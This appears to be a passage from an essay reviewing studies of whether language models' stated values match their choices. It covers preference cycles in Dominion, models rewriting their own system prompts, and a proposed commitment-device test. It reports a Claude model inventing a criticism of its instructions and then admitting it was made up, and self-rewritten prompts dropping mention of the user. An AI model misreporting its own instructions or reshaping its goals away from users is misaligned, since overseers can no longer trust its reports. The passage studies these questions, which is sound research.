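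To test whether preferences survive reflection, researchers asked the models to choose between cards in the game Dominion. Sometimes a model preferred card A to B, B to C, and C to A. When the researchers pointed out such a cycle, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it. This shows that GPT-4 would make its preferences consistent when asked, but not that it would give up an aim, because a player who works out which card is best is still trying to win.

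Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six newer models more freedom. Each began with an empty system prompt and could rewrite it, test the new version in conversations, and repeat this until it decided to stop. Over 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept recurring in the prompts, even in a run of GPT-4o that went through 101 versions. The two Claude models stopped on their own in all 18 of their runs, and GPT-4o did so in one of nine.

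It is somewhat reassuring that these values recurred so often, but the models were writing aims from scratch, whereas Lucassen's mechanism concerns aims that an agent already has. Instructions also affected what they wrote. When Stroganov told them to make themselves happier, eight of the 18 final prompts no longer mentioned a user. A prompt can also change without changing conduct. In a blind comparison of answers from before and after 20 of GPT-4o's revisions, GPT-4o itself was the judge and never reliably preferred one to the other.

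One exchange shows how hard it is to test a model's reflection by asking it to reflect. When a tester invited a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to criticise its instructions, it complained that they used the word "sycophancy" too often, although the word didn't appear in them. When the tester pointed this out, the model agreed that it had made the criticism up. A model that can invent the contents of its instructions can presumably also invent reasons for keeping or dropping them.

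### Inner conflict or sensitivity to wording

A model that praises honesty and then avoids an honest answer may resemble the viewer at midnight, who gives in to an urge against their better judgment. The main alternative explanation is that the model is sensitive to its prompts, so a general question brings out one familiar kind of answer and a scenario brings out another. If so, the model has no standing preference that it fails to act on, and no urge to overcome.

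Much of the evidence fits this reading. In Mahajan and colleagues' study, the gap shrank or grew depending on which answers were permitted. Gu and colleagues noticed that models often tried to stay consistent when the general question and the scenario appeared in the same chat, so an earlier answer can act as a prompt. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were more consistent, but this may partly reflect the order of the options. When they excluded the models with the strongest bias toward options in one position, the trend weakened for everyday questions and almost disappeared for occupational tasks.

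*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that ten models made almost identical choices across 3,000 dilemmas, with correlations of at least 0.99, but those choices were only weakly related to the values the models endorsed. Random sensitivity to wording would have produced more disagreement, though similar training could make all ten models sensitive to the same phrases. The 47 people in the study also showed only a weak link between the values they endorsed and the ones they acted on, so we can't infer what kind of agent something is from this gap alone.

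A better test would measure how much wording alone changes the results. Suppose researchers rank a model's stated values twice, using different wording, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.6. Suppose two rankings based on its choices in differently worded dilemmas also have a correlation of 0.6. Then even if the model acted on exactly the values it stated, a stated ranking and a choice-based one would have a correlation of only about √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6, so that result would be no evidence of a gap between its stated values and its choices. If the correlation were 0.9 within each kind of ranking and 0.2 between the two kinds, wording would be a poor explanation for the difference.

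Ordinary mistakes could also make a model's choices differ from its stated preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces this problem by looking at the last round of games, where a player has no later moves to plan for. Preferences estimated from models' answers to direct questions still didn't match their play, most consistently in how much money the models won for themselves. A mismatch that recurs on the same dimension looks less like noise, though a game and a questionnaire may call for different roles.

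Conflict within an agent would produce a more specific pattern of behaviour. The model should depart from its stated value more often as the temptation grows, however the temptation is worded, and should disown the choice when shown it later in a fresh conversation. It should also be willing to give something up for a commitment device. Researchers could return to the agent that wrote about resisting the temptation to collect coins, and offer to lock the rooms in exchange for some of its points. The model might accept because it has read many stories in which people resist temptation this way, so the researchers would also need to describe the lock as a routine setting, without mentioning temptation. If it accepted the lock under both descriptions, and only when there were enough coins to tempt it back, it would be behaving much like the viewer who hands her key to a neighbour.
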